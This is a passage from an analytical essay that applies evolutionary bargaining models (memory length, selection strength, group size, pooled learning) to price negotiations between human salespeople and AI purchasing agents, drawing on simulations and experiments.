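*F* is 1.0612 at a selection strength of 0.15 and 1.0645 at 0.16, a difference of only 0.3 per cent. But a whole population has to turn mild despite this disadvantage, and in a population of *N* the odds against that grow with *F* raised to the power *N* − 1. Over 99 steps, the 0.3 per cent difference compounds to about 36 per cent. The true figure is slightly lower because in a few switches the mild side turns tough instead.

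Generation time and mutation rate have no such effect because they work in both directions. The population that produces more mutants is usually the one that moves both into a convention and out of it. When mutations are rare and the populations are otherwise equal, the two effects cancel exactly. So a group that differs only in reconsidering its demands more often can gain or lose at the start, but the difference disappears in the long run.

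### The reversal in the bargaining game

The same reasoning applies to a bargaining game with only a Low demand, *L*, and a High demand, *H*, though this is an inference from the biological model. The side that gets High loses *H* − *L* per deal if it softens its demand to Low, while the side that gets Low loses *L* if it holds out for High, because its deals then fail. With demands of 4 and 6, the losses are 2 for softening and 4 for holding out; with demands of 2 and 8, they are 6 and 2.

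If selection is not too strong, softening is the easier way to leave a convention whenever *L* is more than half of *H*. This is also the condition under which the faster side softens first from an even mix. The payoffs that favour slow learners at the start therefore favour strong selection later, and the reverse holds when *L* is less than half of *H*. With demands of 4 and 6, a group that follows earnings closely would be more likely to settle for 4 at first, but over a long enough period it would hold the 6 more of the time.

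The reversal may depend on having only two options, however. Veller and colleagues also tried a version of the Nash demand game in which two players choose any levels *x* and *y* and get nothing if these add up to more than 1. Otherwise, the first player receives

α*x* + (1 − α)*y*

and the second receives the same with *x* and *y* exchanged. When α is large, each player's payoff depends mostly on their own demand, as in ordinary bargaining. The faster population then had the advantage in both the short run and the long run. When α is small, the slower population had it in both. In this version the groups can slide from one split to the next without first giving up a large amount. The analysis is preliminary, but real prices are closer to a sliding scale than to a choice between 4 and 6.

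### When the long run is too far away

With populations of 50, the long run began after about 1,000 to 10,000 generations. If each salesperson reconsiders their demand once a week on average, a generation lasts a week and the wait is about 19 to 190 years.

Larger populations take far longer. When selection acts strongly, the time needed is roughly proportional to

*e*^(*Nw*) / (*Nw*ε*μ*)

where ε*μ* is the chance of a mutation at each birth. With a selection strength of 0.05, going from 50 members to 500 multiplies the time by about 600 million. Veller and colleagues conclude that in such cases the populations will simply stay at the first convention they reach, as in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model. The long run matters when populations are small, when they consist of many small and fairly separate groups, or when payoffs have little influence on behaviour.

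O'Connor similarly judges that groups of simulated bargainers who best-respond to their memories are highly unlikely to switch conventions once they are near one, unless errors are common. She therefore mostly ran simulations without errors and counted how many groups reached each convention first.

### Memory and the other side's mistakes

In the long run, Young's 1993 bargaining model favours the split that is hardest for mistakes to upset. This is the Nash bargaining solution if both groups have equally long memories; otherwise, the group with the shorter memory gets less. Young explains, in a passage O'Connor quotes, that better-informed agents "are less likely to respond to mistakes by the other side".

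Suppose the AI agents remember 10 past demands, people remember 20, and everyone asks for 5. Three mistaken demands for 6 by people are enough to make an agent give in and ask for 4, as with the salesperson who remembered ten demands. A person who remembers 20 gives in only after five. If one demand in a hundred is a mistake, a run of three is 10,000 times as likely as a run of five, so the agents will almost certainly give in first. After that, people ask for 6 and the agents for 4. The agents would have to ask for 5 by mistake four times to get people back down to 5, so the new split is harder to upset than the old one.

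In Young's model, players sample past demands from a record that the whole group shares, so the same few mistakes can influence many of them. If the possible demands lie close together, the argument gives an exact split. Let the agents' share be *x*, their memory *m*ₐ and people's memory *m*ₚ. When the agents ask for a small amount δ too much, people give in after about *m*ₚδ/(10 − *x*) such demands. When people ask for too much, the agents give in after about *m*ₐδ/*x*. The split is hardest to upset where the two numbers are equal:

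*x* = 10 · *m*ₐ/(*m*ₐ + *m*ₚ)

Agents that remember half as much as people would end up with a third of the surplus. The formula assumes that each side values every unit equally and gets nothing when a deal fails. O'Connor adds that when memory length varies within a group, the member with the shortest memory determines how well the whole group does.

A short memory and strong selection both make a group respond quickly, but chance can more easily move a group with a short memory, because it responds to anything recent, including mistakes. Under strong selection, a group responds to payoffs and is harder to push into a demand that earns less. With demands of 4 and 6, a short memory hurts in the long run and strong selection helps.

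Looking one step ahead doesn't necessarily change Young's result. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, added players who predict the other side's best response and then best-respond to it. These players gained in some cases, but when everyone had equally good information about past play, the long-run outcome was still Nash's solution.

### Gallo's networks

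People often learn about past deals from people they know. In *Bargaining and social structure*, Gallo (2011) gave each group its own communication network, through which members heard about past demands. The long-run split depends on the least connected members of each group. They hear about few past deals, so a couple of unusual demands can change their minds, which weakens their whole group's position. A group does best if its members have many connections and nobody has far fewer than the rest.

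Gallo compared this prediction with prices at New York's Fulton fish market, where Asian buyers paid white sellers significantly less than white buyers did for the same fish. Sociological studies describe Asian immigrants' networks as very dense. The price difference appeared only after a few hours of trading, and prices became less varied over time among Asian buyers but not among white buyers. One would expect both patterns if information were spreading faster among the Asian buyers. The evidence is indirect, though, because Gallo inferred how closely connected the buyers were from research on other settings.

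The laboratory evidence is more direct. *Communication Networks in Markets* (Gallo, 2020) reports an experiment in which subjects bargained in networks of six, with a different network in each of four treatments. Subjects assigned to dense or evenly connected networks got better deals, and what they got did not depend on their own position in the network. However, the experiment varied how much people could learn about past deals, not how quickly they changed their demands.

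Gallo's 2011 paper also considers buyers and sellers who share one communication network. If everyone in the network has the same number of equally strong connections and the two sides are otherwise alike, the long-run split is 50–50. A shared record of past deals could therefore remove an advantage that separate records would create.

### Deviations on purpose

A salesperson who asks for 6 when the custom is 5 may hope to change the custom. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, assume that people depart from a convention only to seek terms that would benefit them if enough others followed. Their examples include employers who lock out workers they consider too demanding.

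One of their examples uses a game in which both sides get nothing unless they name the same contract. The three contracts give the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. The groups spend most of the long run at 12 and 20 if departures are accidental, and at 5 and 60 if they are deliberate.

The difference comes from which side has to move first. In a switch from the 12–20 contract to the 5–60 contract, the second side gains 40, so it does best to accept if a quarter of the first side names the new contract by accident. If the second side has to force the change deliberately, about 71 per cent of its members must insist on 60 before the first side will settle for 5. Accidental switches therefore start with the side that loses by them. Naidu and colleagues consider this an implausible account of how customs such as crop shares have changed.

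Accidental and deliberate deviations lead to the same split in the Nash demand game, so Young's result doesn't depend on the deviations being mistakes. But Naidu and colleagues find that when deviations are deliberate, the long run favours the group whose members deviate more often. It also favours the smaller group, because a large share of a small group is more likely to deviate at once by chance. A company could program its agents to ask for slightly more than the going rate on some orders. If this model applied, the agents would gain by doing so more often, whatever their learning speed.

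### Which case human–AI bargaining resembles

People and AI agents have only recently begun to bargain with each other, so the models of early settlement probably fit best for now. In a large market where both sides follow their earnings closely, the first convention could last longer than anyone is planning for. A supplier with six salespeople who deal mostly with one buyer's agent is closer to the small populations in which conventions change. Both judgements are inferences from models that were not about AI.

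AI agents could also make the long run arrive sooner through a mechanism that these models leave out. The models treat mistakes as independent, so many are very unlikely to occur together. But if a company replaces the model behind its agents and they start demanding 6, they all deviate on the same day, even if the company didn't intend to change its terms. A salesperson who remembers 20 demands, and needs five such deviations to change their mind, would see them within five orders.

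A researcher could find out which case applies by comparing order records from many separate markets. The records would need to include both sides' opening demands, the deals that failed, and the dates on which the company changed its agents' model or instructions. Early settlement is the better description if the markets' terms still reflect their opening demands after several years, while the long-run models are better if markets that started differently have drifted towards the same split.

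Where a convention has changed, the records would show who departed from it first. If the side that gained from the change usually moved first, the deviations were probably deliberate, whereas drift or error is more likely if it was usually the side that lost. The number of unusual demands each side faced before giving in would roughly measure its memory. Even an agent that stores every order could have a short memory in this sense, if its developer trains it only on the most recent ones.

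## What counts as an AI agent's adaptation speed

A purchasing agent can answer a salesperson within seconds and still make the same request, for 6, on every order for a year. Whether it counts as a fast learner depends on which changes in its behaviour one measures and over what period. At least five kinds of change can alter how an AI agent bargains, and each can happen at a different rate.

### Five ways an agent's bargaining can change

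An agent can change its offer from one message to the next. *EvolveMAS* (2026), which presents a system for agents that learn from their interactions, describes a simulated sale in which the seller asks for $58.60 and the buyer's agent counters with $44 on its next turn. The agent takes the seller's price into account because that price is now part of the language model's input text. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

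Models differ widely in how much they change their positions during a conversation. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) scored negotiators on how rigidly they held theirs. People scored 0.64 to 0.72, a buyer running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008, and a seller running on GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74.

Stored memory carries lessons from one negotiation to the next. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tested an agent in simulated trade talks among six countries. Each episode covered five years, with one round of talks a year, and the agent kept notes on its counterparts, the terms they signed and how those terms worked out. Over 20 episodes, its score on an index of economic health rose from 58.2 to 73.2 with no change to its weights. A version that carried nothing over between episodes reached 65.2. Memory improved the agent's negotiating, but the index doesn't measure how much the agent won from its counterparts,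 so its share of the gains may not have changed.

The company that runs an agent can also edit its instructions. An employee could do this in minutes, and every copy of the agent would follow the new instructions from the next deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. Each prompt stated how much value a deal would lose with every round of delay, which set how patient the agent should be. These patience settings accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the study's design could explain in how the agents split the value. However, each agent knew the other's setting as well as its own, which a human salesperson would not.

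Further training changes a model's weights. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes training the company's coding model on live interactions with users and reports five hours between new versions. Daily Dose of DS, which dates Cursor's account to March 2026, treats five hours as the fastest pace, not a fixed schedule. Composer doesn't bargain, but a company could in principle train a purchasing agent on its deals in the same way.

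Finally, the company can replace the underlying model. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with the dates 14 April and 7 August 2025 in their names, 115 days apart. The split of the surplus also varied by model when Liang and Xu had each one bargain against itself. Buyers averaged 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's.

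People also change at several speeds. A salesperson can ask for something different on the next order, but may have a habitual opening price that takes longer to change. A workplace custom can outlast the people who started it. Laws on payment terms or cancelled orders change even more slowly. The intervals for people in this table are rough estimates.

| What changes | Example | Typical interval |
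|---|---|---|
| An agent's next message | A counteroffer to the seller's asking price | Seconds |
| An agent's stored memory | Notes on how earlier terms worked out | One deal or one batch of deals |
| An agent's instructions | A patience setting in the prompt | Whenever the company edits them |
| An agent's weights, through further training | Cursor's Composer | As little as five hours |
| An agent's underlying model | GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | About four months |
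| A person's next demand | A higher price on the next order | Days or a week |
| A person's habit | A usual opening price | Weeks or months |
| A workplace custom | What new salespeople learn to expect | Months or years |
| The law | Limits on payment terms | Years |

### What the models' quantities correspond to

The bargaining models describe speed through four quantities: how often a player revises its behaviour, how strongly it responds to payoffs, how much of the past it averages over, and how often it tries something new. A learning rule called experience-weighted attraction helps to separate them. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) uses a version of the rule as a benchmark because it imitates human learning fairly well. In a simplified form, a player keeps a score *A*_*d* for each demand *d*, updates the scores after a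 deal, and then picks its next demand:

*A*_*d* ← φ*A*_*d* + (1 − φ)π_*d*

chance of choosing *d* is proportional to *e*^(λ*A*_*d*)

Here π_*d* is what demand *d* would have earned in the latest deal. The number φ sets how much past deals count. At 0.9, the score behaves like an average over roughly the last ten deals, and at 0.99 over roughly the last hundred. The number λ sets how strongly the player follows the scores. If λ is 1, a demand whose score is higher by 1 is 2.7 times as likely. A lower λ makes the player try low-scoring demands more often. Neither number sets how often the player applies the update.

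In the self-tuning version of the rule, φ falls when the other side's recent behaviour differs from its past behaviour, so the same player can have a longer memory in a settled market than in a changing one.

None of these quantities applies to an AI agent as a whole. The next table gives a plausible but inferred match for each kind of change.

| What changes | How strongly it responds to payoffs | Past it averages over | How it tries something new |
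|---|---|---|---|
| Next message | Depends on the prompt and earlier training | The current conversation | Random variation in the model's replies |
| Stored memory | Depends on which past deals the agent looks up | The records it looks up | Lessons that suggest a different approach |
| Instructions | Depends on how managers react to results | The deals in their report | Deliberate tests |
| Further training | Depends on the reward and the size of each update | The deals in the training data | Random variation during training |
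| New model | Usually not at all to this market's payoffs | Usually none of this market's deals | The whole model is new |

The design of an agent's memory can set these quantities. For example, the agent that Kong and colleagues built looks up records involving the same partner and product, then ranks them by how well the terms turned out. It therefore gives more weight to payoffs than an agent that rereads its latest conversations would.

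A human salesperson may base the next demand on a few remembered orders, while a workplace custom reflects the orders of many colleagues. A law changes in response to payoffs only after somebody has complained and a legislature has acted.

### Quick replies and unchanging demands

Researchers had to distinguish fast computing from fast learning well before language models. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, noted that many learning algorithms needed thousands of interactions even in simple games, while experimenters could expect people to complete about 100 at most. Such an algorithm could choose each move almost instantly and still have learned little by the end of an experiment. A newer algorithm, S++, learned to cooperate with a copy of itself within 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In an experiment with 58 people, it did about as well against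 people as people did against one another.

Language models also reply quickly, but they don't necessarily learn from a record of past deals. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiate a price 20 times. Each could read the full history of their earlier negotiations. The researchers tried all 49 pairings of seven prompts, which included instructions to value fairness or to respond in kind. In most pairings, the agents' rewards in the last five negotiations were about the same as in the first five.

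Liu and colleagues then gave one agent a second language model that imitated its opponent, based on their past negotiations. Before each message, the agent drafted five options, simulated how the conversation would go after each, and sent the one with the best simulated result. Its results now improved as the negotiations went on, although its weights hadn't changed. Giving a model more time to think was much less reliable, and sometimes led to worse results than the ordinary model's.

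Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Sohail and colleagues had people and language models play 150 rounds of a game as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that anticipated the employee's reasoning. In one version, the prompt asked the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

| Employee | Rounds in which it changed its choice | Average payoff |
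|---|---|---|
| People | 45.5% | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek | 0.4% | 0.359 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 0.371 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict first | 69.6% | 0.556 |
| GPT-5 | 53.1% | 0.533 |

With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 barely changed their choices and earned much less than people. When GPT-4.1 had to make a prediction, it changed its choice more often than people did and earned about as much as they did. The frequency of changes is only a crude measure of learning, since a player could also switch at random, but the comparison shows that the same model can play rigidly or responsively depending on the prompt.

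Some models learn faster than people when there is a stable pattern to find. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 411 people in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Against bots with fixed patterns, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reached a near-best win rate sooner than people, who eventually reached a similar rate. GPT-OSS-120B got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't use a long history well. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), five models learned to pick profitable decks of cards faster than people, and four of them also found a hidden matching rule sooner.

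These card tasks didn't require anyone to agree, and rock-paper-scissors has no surplus to divide. A salesperson, unlike the bots, doesn't follow a fixed pattern. The stagnation that Liu and colleagues found is more relevant to bargaining, although it comes from one 2025 model negotiating with itself.

Agents that start out like people may not adapt in the same direction. Bin Tareaf had groups of four agents decide over ten rounds how much to pay into a common pool. People usually contribute less as this game goes on. Eight of eleven small models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none did in the last. Of the eleven, seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed exactly the same amount, and one contributed less.

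Language models may also weigh the past differently from people. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models favoured whichever option had most recently given the best result, much more strongly than people did. Such an agent could behave as if it had a short memory even with access to years of records, and a short memory is a long-run disadvantage in Young's model.

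### Pooled experience across copies

A company may run thousands of copies of one agent. If each copy starts every conversation with only its instructions, one salesperson's refusal does not affect what the agent tells the next. Sharing a record of deals among the copies can spread a lesson from one conversation to all of them. This lets the company learn quickly about the market as a whole, but it can also make the agents hard for any one salesperson to influence.

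Liu and colleagues explain a learning rule, fictitious play, that makes this easy to calculate. It works like the memory rule, except that the player uses the entire history. Suppose the possible demands are 4 and 6, sellers have always asked for 4, and the agent asks for 6. The agent will switch to 4 once more than a third of the demands in its record are for 6. If the record holds *n* old demands for 4, the switch takes more than *n*/2 new demands for 6.

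When the agent keeps a separate record of ten orders for each seller, a seller who holds out for 6 changes the agent's behavior after six orders. With a pooled record of 10,000 orders, the change takes 5,001 orders, which one seller with one order a week could never reach alone. If the agent handles 3,000 orders a day and all the sellers hold out together, its behavior changes on the second day. If only a fifth of them hold out, the share of demands for 6 never rises above a fifth, and the agent's behavior never changes.

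So a pooled agent can be both slow and fast, depending on who is trying to change its behaviour. A company can also combine the two approaches by keeping one database but looking up only the current seller's records. Storing more doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) distinguishes experience that an agent keeps outside the model, in prompts, memories and tools, from experience that training builds into the model's weights. It reports that storing or retrieving more knowledge outside the model brought little improvement, and warns that a weak model can draw misleading lessons from feedback.

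### Who is faster when an agent's policy changes monthly

Suppose a company's purchasing agent handles 3,000 orders a day for 21,000 sellers, each of whom fills one order a week. All copies of the agent follow one policy, which the company revises every 30 days after reviewing that month's orders. Each seller reconsiders their demand every week and remembers the last ten orders. Both sides test an unusual demand on 1 per cent of orders.

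| Measure of speed | Purchasing agent | One seller | Faster side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer an offer | Seconds | Minutes or hours | Agent |
| Revisions in 30 days | 1 | About 4 | Seller |
| Orders between revisions | 90,000 | 1 | Seller |
| Share of its side that one revision can change | All copies | One seller in 21,000 | Agent |
| Past it averages over, in orders | 90,000 | 10 | Seller |
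| Past it averages over, in time | 30 days | 10 weeks | Agent |
| Tests it can learn from in 30 days | 900 | About 0.04 | Agent |

The two rows on memory contradict each other because the agent gains experience so much faster. The last row doesn't show that the sellers as a group try as many unusual demands as the agent does, about 30 a day, though each seller learns only from their own. The table omits how strongly either side responds to payoffs because the schedule alone isn't enough to determine it.

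Suppose that both sides have been asking for 5 and the company changes its policy to 6 on the first day of the month. Each seller's first three orders fail, which, as calculated earlier, is enough to make someone who remembers ten demands switch to 4. From day 22, every order pays the company 6. The sellers have finished adjusting before the company next revises its policy. The split here depends on how soon each side revises its demand, and the sellers get the smaller share because they do so sooner.

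The agent's instant replies did not contribute to this. If the company had revised its policy every night to suit that day's demands, it would have found on the first evening that all 3,000 sellers had asked for 5 and gone back to 5 the next day.

Whether the company keeps the new policy at the end of the month depends on how much of the past it considers. The policy earned 1.8 per order over all 90,000 orders, compared with 5 before the change, but it earned 6 per order over the last week. A manager who looks at the monthly average would probably drop the policy, while one who looks only at the last week would keep it.

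The result would also differ if the policy let the agent drop to 5 whenever a seller refused 4. Orders would then go through at 5 from the first day. The agent's policy would still change only once a month, but its behaviour within each conversation would determine the terms.

### What a useful measurement would record

A researcher could measure an agent's adaptation speed by abruptly changing what its counterparts ask for and recording how long the agent takes to change its own demands. The researcher should measure this time in both orders and days, for both the agent's opening demand and the terms it finally accepts. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used a sudden change of this kind in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It reported that people adapted more slowly than the best model, but the comparison is weak because only ten people took part.

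The researcher would need to know when the company changed the agent, including its memory and weights. Otherwise, a new version that asks for less could look like an agent that has learned to concede. Repeating the test with the memory switched off, as Kong and colleagues did, would show how much of the change in its behavior comes from stored experience. To find out whether copies of the agent share what they learn, the researcher could have one group of sellers insist on 6 and check whether the agent's demands to other sellers change.

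Payoffs alone are a poor measure of learning, because an agent can earn more without changing its behaviour if the other side gives way. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) therefore tracks how people's and agents' choices change with experience as well as how well they perform. A bargaining study could do the same by logging every demand and what each side could have earned elsewhere. Varying the payoffs while keeping the sellers' demands the same would show how strongly the agent responds to payoffs. The share of unusual demands in a settled market would show how often the agent tries something new.

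Fitting a learning model to such records can mislead. Sohail and colleagues estimated learning rates for both people and language models, but they think the links between these rates and behaviour can be interpreted only for people, partly because copies of the same model hardly differed. For DeepSeek with its ordinary prompt, the best-fitting learning model predicted that the employee would work in 66 per cent of rounds, but the actual figure was 1.4 per cent. Before treating a fitted rate as an agent's speed, a researcher should check that a simulated agent with that rate makes roughly the same demands as the real one.

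## What happens when AI agents outnumber people

A company can send thousands of agents into a market that has only a few hundred salespeople. Each salesperson then deals with agents all day, while any one agent rarely meets a person. This extra practice may help people learn faster, even if an agent learns more from each deal. When the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, the side that learns faster tends to concede, so being outnumbered puts people at a disadvantage.

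### Why a small group learns faster

Bruner simulated two groups whose members bargained with insiders and outsiders and could ask for different amounts from each. Members of both groups had the same preferences and abilities. If *s* is the share of a member's meetings that are with outsiders, the member's average payoff is

(1 − *s*) · (payoff against insiders) + *s* · (payoff against outsiders)

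When one group makes up 1 per cent of the population, *s* is 0.01 for the majority and 0.99 for the minority. A majority member who asks too much of outsiders loses almost nothing overall, so replicator dynamics barely reduce that demand. A minority member who makes the same mistake loses heavily. The minority therefore adapts quickly to the majority, usually by asking for 4, and the majority slowly learns to ask for 6.

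When the two groups were the same size, nearly 60 per cent of Bruner's simulations ended in an even split, and the rest favoured each group equally often. When one group made up only 1 per cent of the population, it ended up with 4 in about 62 per cent of simulations and with 6 in less than 7 per cent.

A short calculation gives similar figures. Suppose the minority adjusts instantly and every opening mix of majority demands is equally likely. Asking for 4 is then the minority's best reply if more than a fifth of the majority ask for 6 and fewer than two-thirds ask for 4. That holds for 62 per cent of the possible mixes, while asking for 6 is best for only about 8 per cent. Making the minority smaller than 1 per cent would therefore change little.

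Bruner modelled social groups, so applying the result to people among AI agents is an inference. The result also depends on the payoffs, as the effect of adaptation speed does. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2022) describes simulations in which majorities did better when the penalty for conflict was high and minorities did better when it was low.

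When Bruner let players misjudge each other's group, a minority of 25 per cent was at a disadvantage only if players judged correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. With more errors, the even split became overwhelmingly likely. Salespeople who negotiate by email and often can't tell an agent from a human buyer might therefore avoid this disadvantage.

### How numbers can cancel an agent's speed

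Bruner's groups differed only in size, but AI agents may also learn more from each meeting than people do. Extending his model can combine the two effects, but the resulting condition is derived from the model and is not a published finding.

Let *p* be the AI agents' share of all bargainers. Let *a* be the update rate of an AI agent, meaning how much one meeting changes its behaviour, and *h* the update rate of a person. Assume that everyone meets at random and that each agent and each person learns separately. In a large population, a share *p* of a person's meetings are with agents, and a share 1 − *p* of an agent's meetings are with people. Multiplying meetings by update rates gives the speed at which each side adapts to the other:

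agents adapting to people: *a*(1 − *p*)

people adapting to agents: *hp*

The AI side is effectively faster only if *a*(1 − *p*) is greater than *hp*, or

*a*/*h* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to agents that learn three times as much from a meeting as people do. The last column, calculated by solving the replicator equations, gives the share of starting points from which people get the 6 when the only possible demands are 4 and 6.

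| AI share of bargainers | *a*/*h* needed for equal speed | Effective speeds if *a*/*h* is 3 | People get the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Agents 3 times as fast | 56% |
| 90% | 9 | People 3 times as fast | 44% |
| 99% | 99 | People 33 times as fast | 36% |

Agents that would probably concede in a balanced market are therefore more likely to get the larger share once they make up 90 per cent of it. The update rate at which the two effects cancel is eleven times higher at 99 per cent than at 90. People's odds fall much more slowly, because the balance point limits how much speed matters. When a demand of 5 is available, Bruner's simulations suggest a larger effect, and much of it comes from even splits becoming less common.

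Higher stakes also speed up adaptation; under replicator dynamics, doubling all of a side's payoffs doubles its speed. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models senior and junior researchers who settle on a norm for ordering authors. When senior researchers are expected to contribute more, they lose more if a collaboration fails, so they adapt faster and accept a norm that favours their juniors. Agents that make up 90 per cent of a market need to learn 9 times as much per meeting as people to match their speed when stakes are equal, and 27 times as much if a lost order matters three times as much to a salesperson as to an agent.

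### When meetings are not random

Every deal between an agent and a person counts once for each group, so both groups have the same total. If 900 agents and 100 people make 1,800 such deals in a week, an agent averages 2 and a person averages 18. If people start to prefer human partners and the total falls to 900, the averages become 1 and 9, so a person still makes nine times as many of these deals as an agent.

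Bruner makes the same point with a minority of 20 per cent. If meetings are random, minority members meet outsiders 80 per cent of the time and majority members 20 per cent. If each group meets its own members more often, the figures might fall to 64 and 16 per cent, but the ratio is still four to one. In his simulations, the minority was still just as likely to end up with the worse terms, but it lost less because it met the majority less often. By this reasoning, a salesperson who seeks out human buyers can protect some income but won't get better terms from agents.

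The averages can mislead if many agents never bargain with people. If a market has 99 agents for every person but only 9 of them deal with people, the relevant ratio is 9 to 1, because the other 90 don't influence the convention.

The number of partners can also affect the outcome independently of speed. O'Connor describes simulations with Hannah Rubin in which players on a network occasionally switched to the best response to their current partners. Minority members had more partners in the other group and were again more likely to end up asking for Low when Low was above 3.

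For example, suppose that half of each side asks for 4 and half for 6, and that each person deals with nine agents, while each agent deals with one person. An agent does best to ask for 6 if its one partner asks for 4, which happens half the time. A person does better by asking for 6 only if at most two of the nine agents ask for 6, which happens about 9 per cent of the time. People would therefore mostly start by asking for 4 even if both sides revised their demands equally often, an effect that the condition on *a*/*h* leaves out.

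### When learning does not depend on meetings

Under myopic best-response dynamics, a fixed fraction of each group switches in every period to the best response to the other group's latest mix of demands. Bruner found no effect of group size in simulations of this rule. O'Connor explains that payoffs don't directly affect how fast a strategy spreads under it. The best demand to make of outsiders is the same however often a player meets them, so group size gives neither side an advantage when both revise at the same rate. If the rates differ, the share *p* still drops out of the condition, and the AI side is faster whenever *a* is greater than *h*, where *a* and *h* now stand for the fractions of AI agents and people that revise per period.

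Bruner notes an exception in which the smaller group changes faster because the same number of members revise in each group, instead of the same fraction. O'Connor's simulations also use best responses but do show an effect of size, because under the memory rule players learn only from their own meetings.

The effect of group size on how fast AI agents adapt therefore depends on where they get their information. If a company updates its agents every night from market-wide price data, adding more agents doesn't slow their adaptation. Salespeople who learn only from their own deals would still adapt faster as the number of agents they meet grows. If the salespeople also saw market-wide prices and revised their demands on a fixed schedule, group size would no longer affect how fast either side learns.

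### When many agents share one policy

The condition assumes separate learners, but thousands of agents may follow one policy that learns from all their deals. Suppose 990 agents each bargain once a week with one of only 10 people, so each person makes 99 deals a week, and everyone follows the memory rule. The time a learner takes to replace its whole memory depends on how many deals it learns from each week and how many it remembers.

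| Learner | Deals seen per week | Deals remembered | Time to replace the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 99 | 10 | Less than a day |
| An agent learning alone | 1 | 10 | 10 weeks |
| A shared policy with a short record | 990 | 10 | Less than 2 hours |
| A shared policy with a long record | 990 | 9,900 | 10 weeks |

The AI side adapts faster than people with the short record, even though agents still outnumber them 99 to 1. With the long record, it adapts as slowly as when each agent learned alone. Whether sharing a policy cancels the effect of numbers therefore depends on how much of the past the policy considers.

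The condition still works if we count separate learners instead of agents. One policy facing 10 people adapts faster than they do if a deal changes it more than a tenth as much as a deal changes a person. The short record easily meets this condition. The long record doesn't, because a deal makes up only 1/9,900 of it but a tenth of a person's memory.

A shared policy could also remove an advantage that small groups may have in the long run. As described earlier, a large share of a group is more likely to depart from a convention at the same time by chance if the group is small. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) shows that when people depart from conventions deliberately, this effect can preserve an unequal convention that benefits a small elite, because the disadvantaged group is too large for enough of its members to rebel at once.

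If departures from the best response are random mistakes, larger groups do better instead. Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Neary that supports the view that departures are deliberate. Subjects departed from their best response 20.85 per cent of the time when that response was the option they liked less, but only 2.25 per cent when it was the option they preferred.

People outnumbered by AI agents could benefit in the same way from being few, but only if the agents depart from the convention independently of one another. Agents that share a policy may not do so.

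### The experiment with people

Mohseni and colleagues tested whether group size alone can put people at a disadvantage. They ran 14 sessions with eight people each, for a total of 112 participants. Each session lasted 100 rounds, and the software randomly assigned six people to one group and two to the other. Participants bargained only with the other group, so the two minority members played every round, while majority members played about 33 rounds on average. Ten sessions took place online and four in a laboratory.

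Participants didn't know there were groups. They could "choose 4" or "choose 6", and saw both players' choices and payoffs after each round they played. Each received $7 plus their average payoff, in dollars, from five randomly chosen rounds. Mohseni and colleagues left out the demand of 5 because people in laboratory games are strongly drawn to fair splits. The result is therefore weak evidence about bargaining where an even split is possible.

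| | Minority | Majority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for 4 in the last 20 rounds | 69% | 50% | 19 points |

In the first 20 rounds, the difference had been only 2 points. Its growth was statistically significant (*p* = 0.027) and supports the idea that learning produced the difference. Sessions varied widely. In the last 20 rounds, the minority asked for 4 more often than the majority did in nine of the 14 sessions. The difference was 92 points in one session, while in another the majority asked for 4 more often by 41 points.

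The difference at the end had a *p*-value of 0.04, meaning that if group size had no effect, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about 4 per cent of the time. The power was 0.58, meaning that an experiment like this would detect a true effect of the observed size only 58 per cent of the time. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive, not conclusive.

The reported figures match a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08 using the mean and variance in the paper's text. It would give just under 0.05 using the session results printed in the paper, which average slightly higher at 21 points, so the evidence is not strong in either case.

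Majority members often failed to take advantage of a minority that asked for 4. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that majority members may have disliked unequal splits or avoided risk. The incentive to ask for 6 was also weak on average. Against opponents who ask for 4 in 69 per cent of rounds, asking for 6 earns about 4.1 per round, barely more than the 4 guaranteed by asking for 4.

Another weakness is that every session had groups of six and two, so minority members had played about three times as many rounds as majority members by the end. If people simply ask for less with experience, whatever the other side does, the same difference would appear. Sessions with two groups of four could have tested this by showing whether people with equal experience also came to ask for 4 more often.

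Nobody appears to have published a replication. In Tremewan's *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* (2010), two players from one group and one from another divided money by majority rule, and the lone player also earned significantly less. But the two players from the same group often split the money between themselves, so the result doesn't depend on how quickly anyone learned.

### A test with AI agents in the majority

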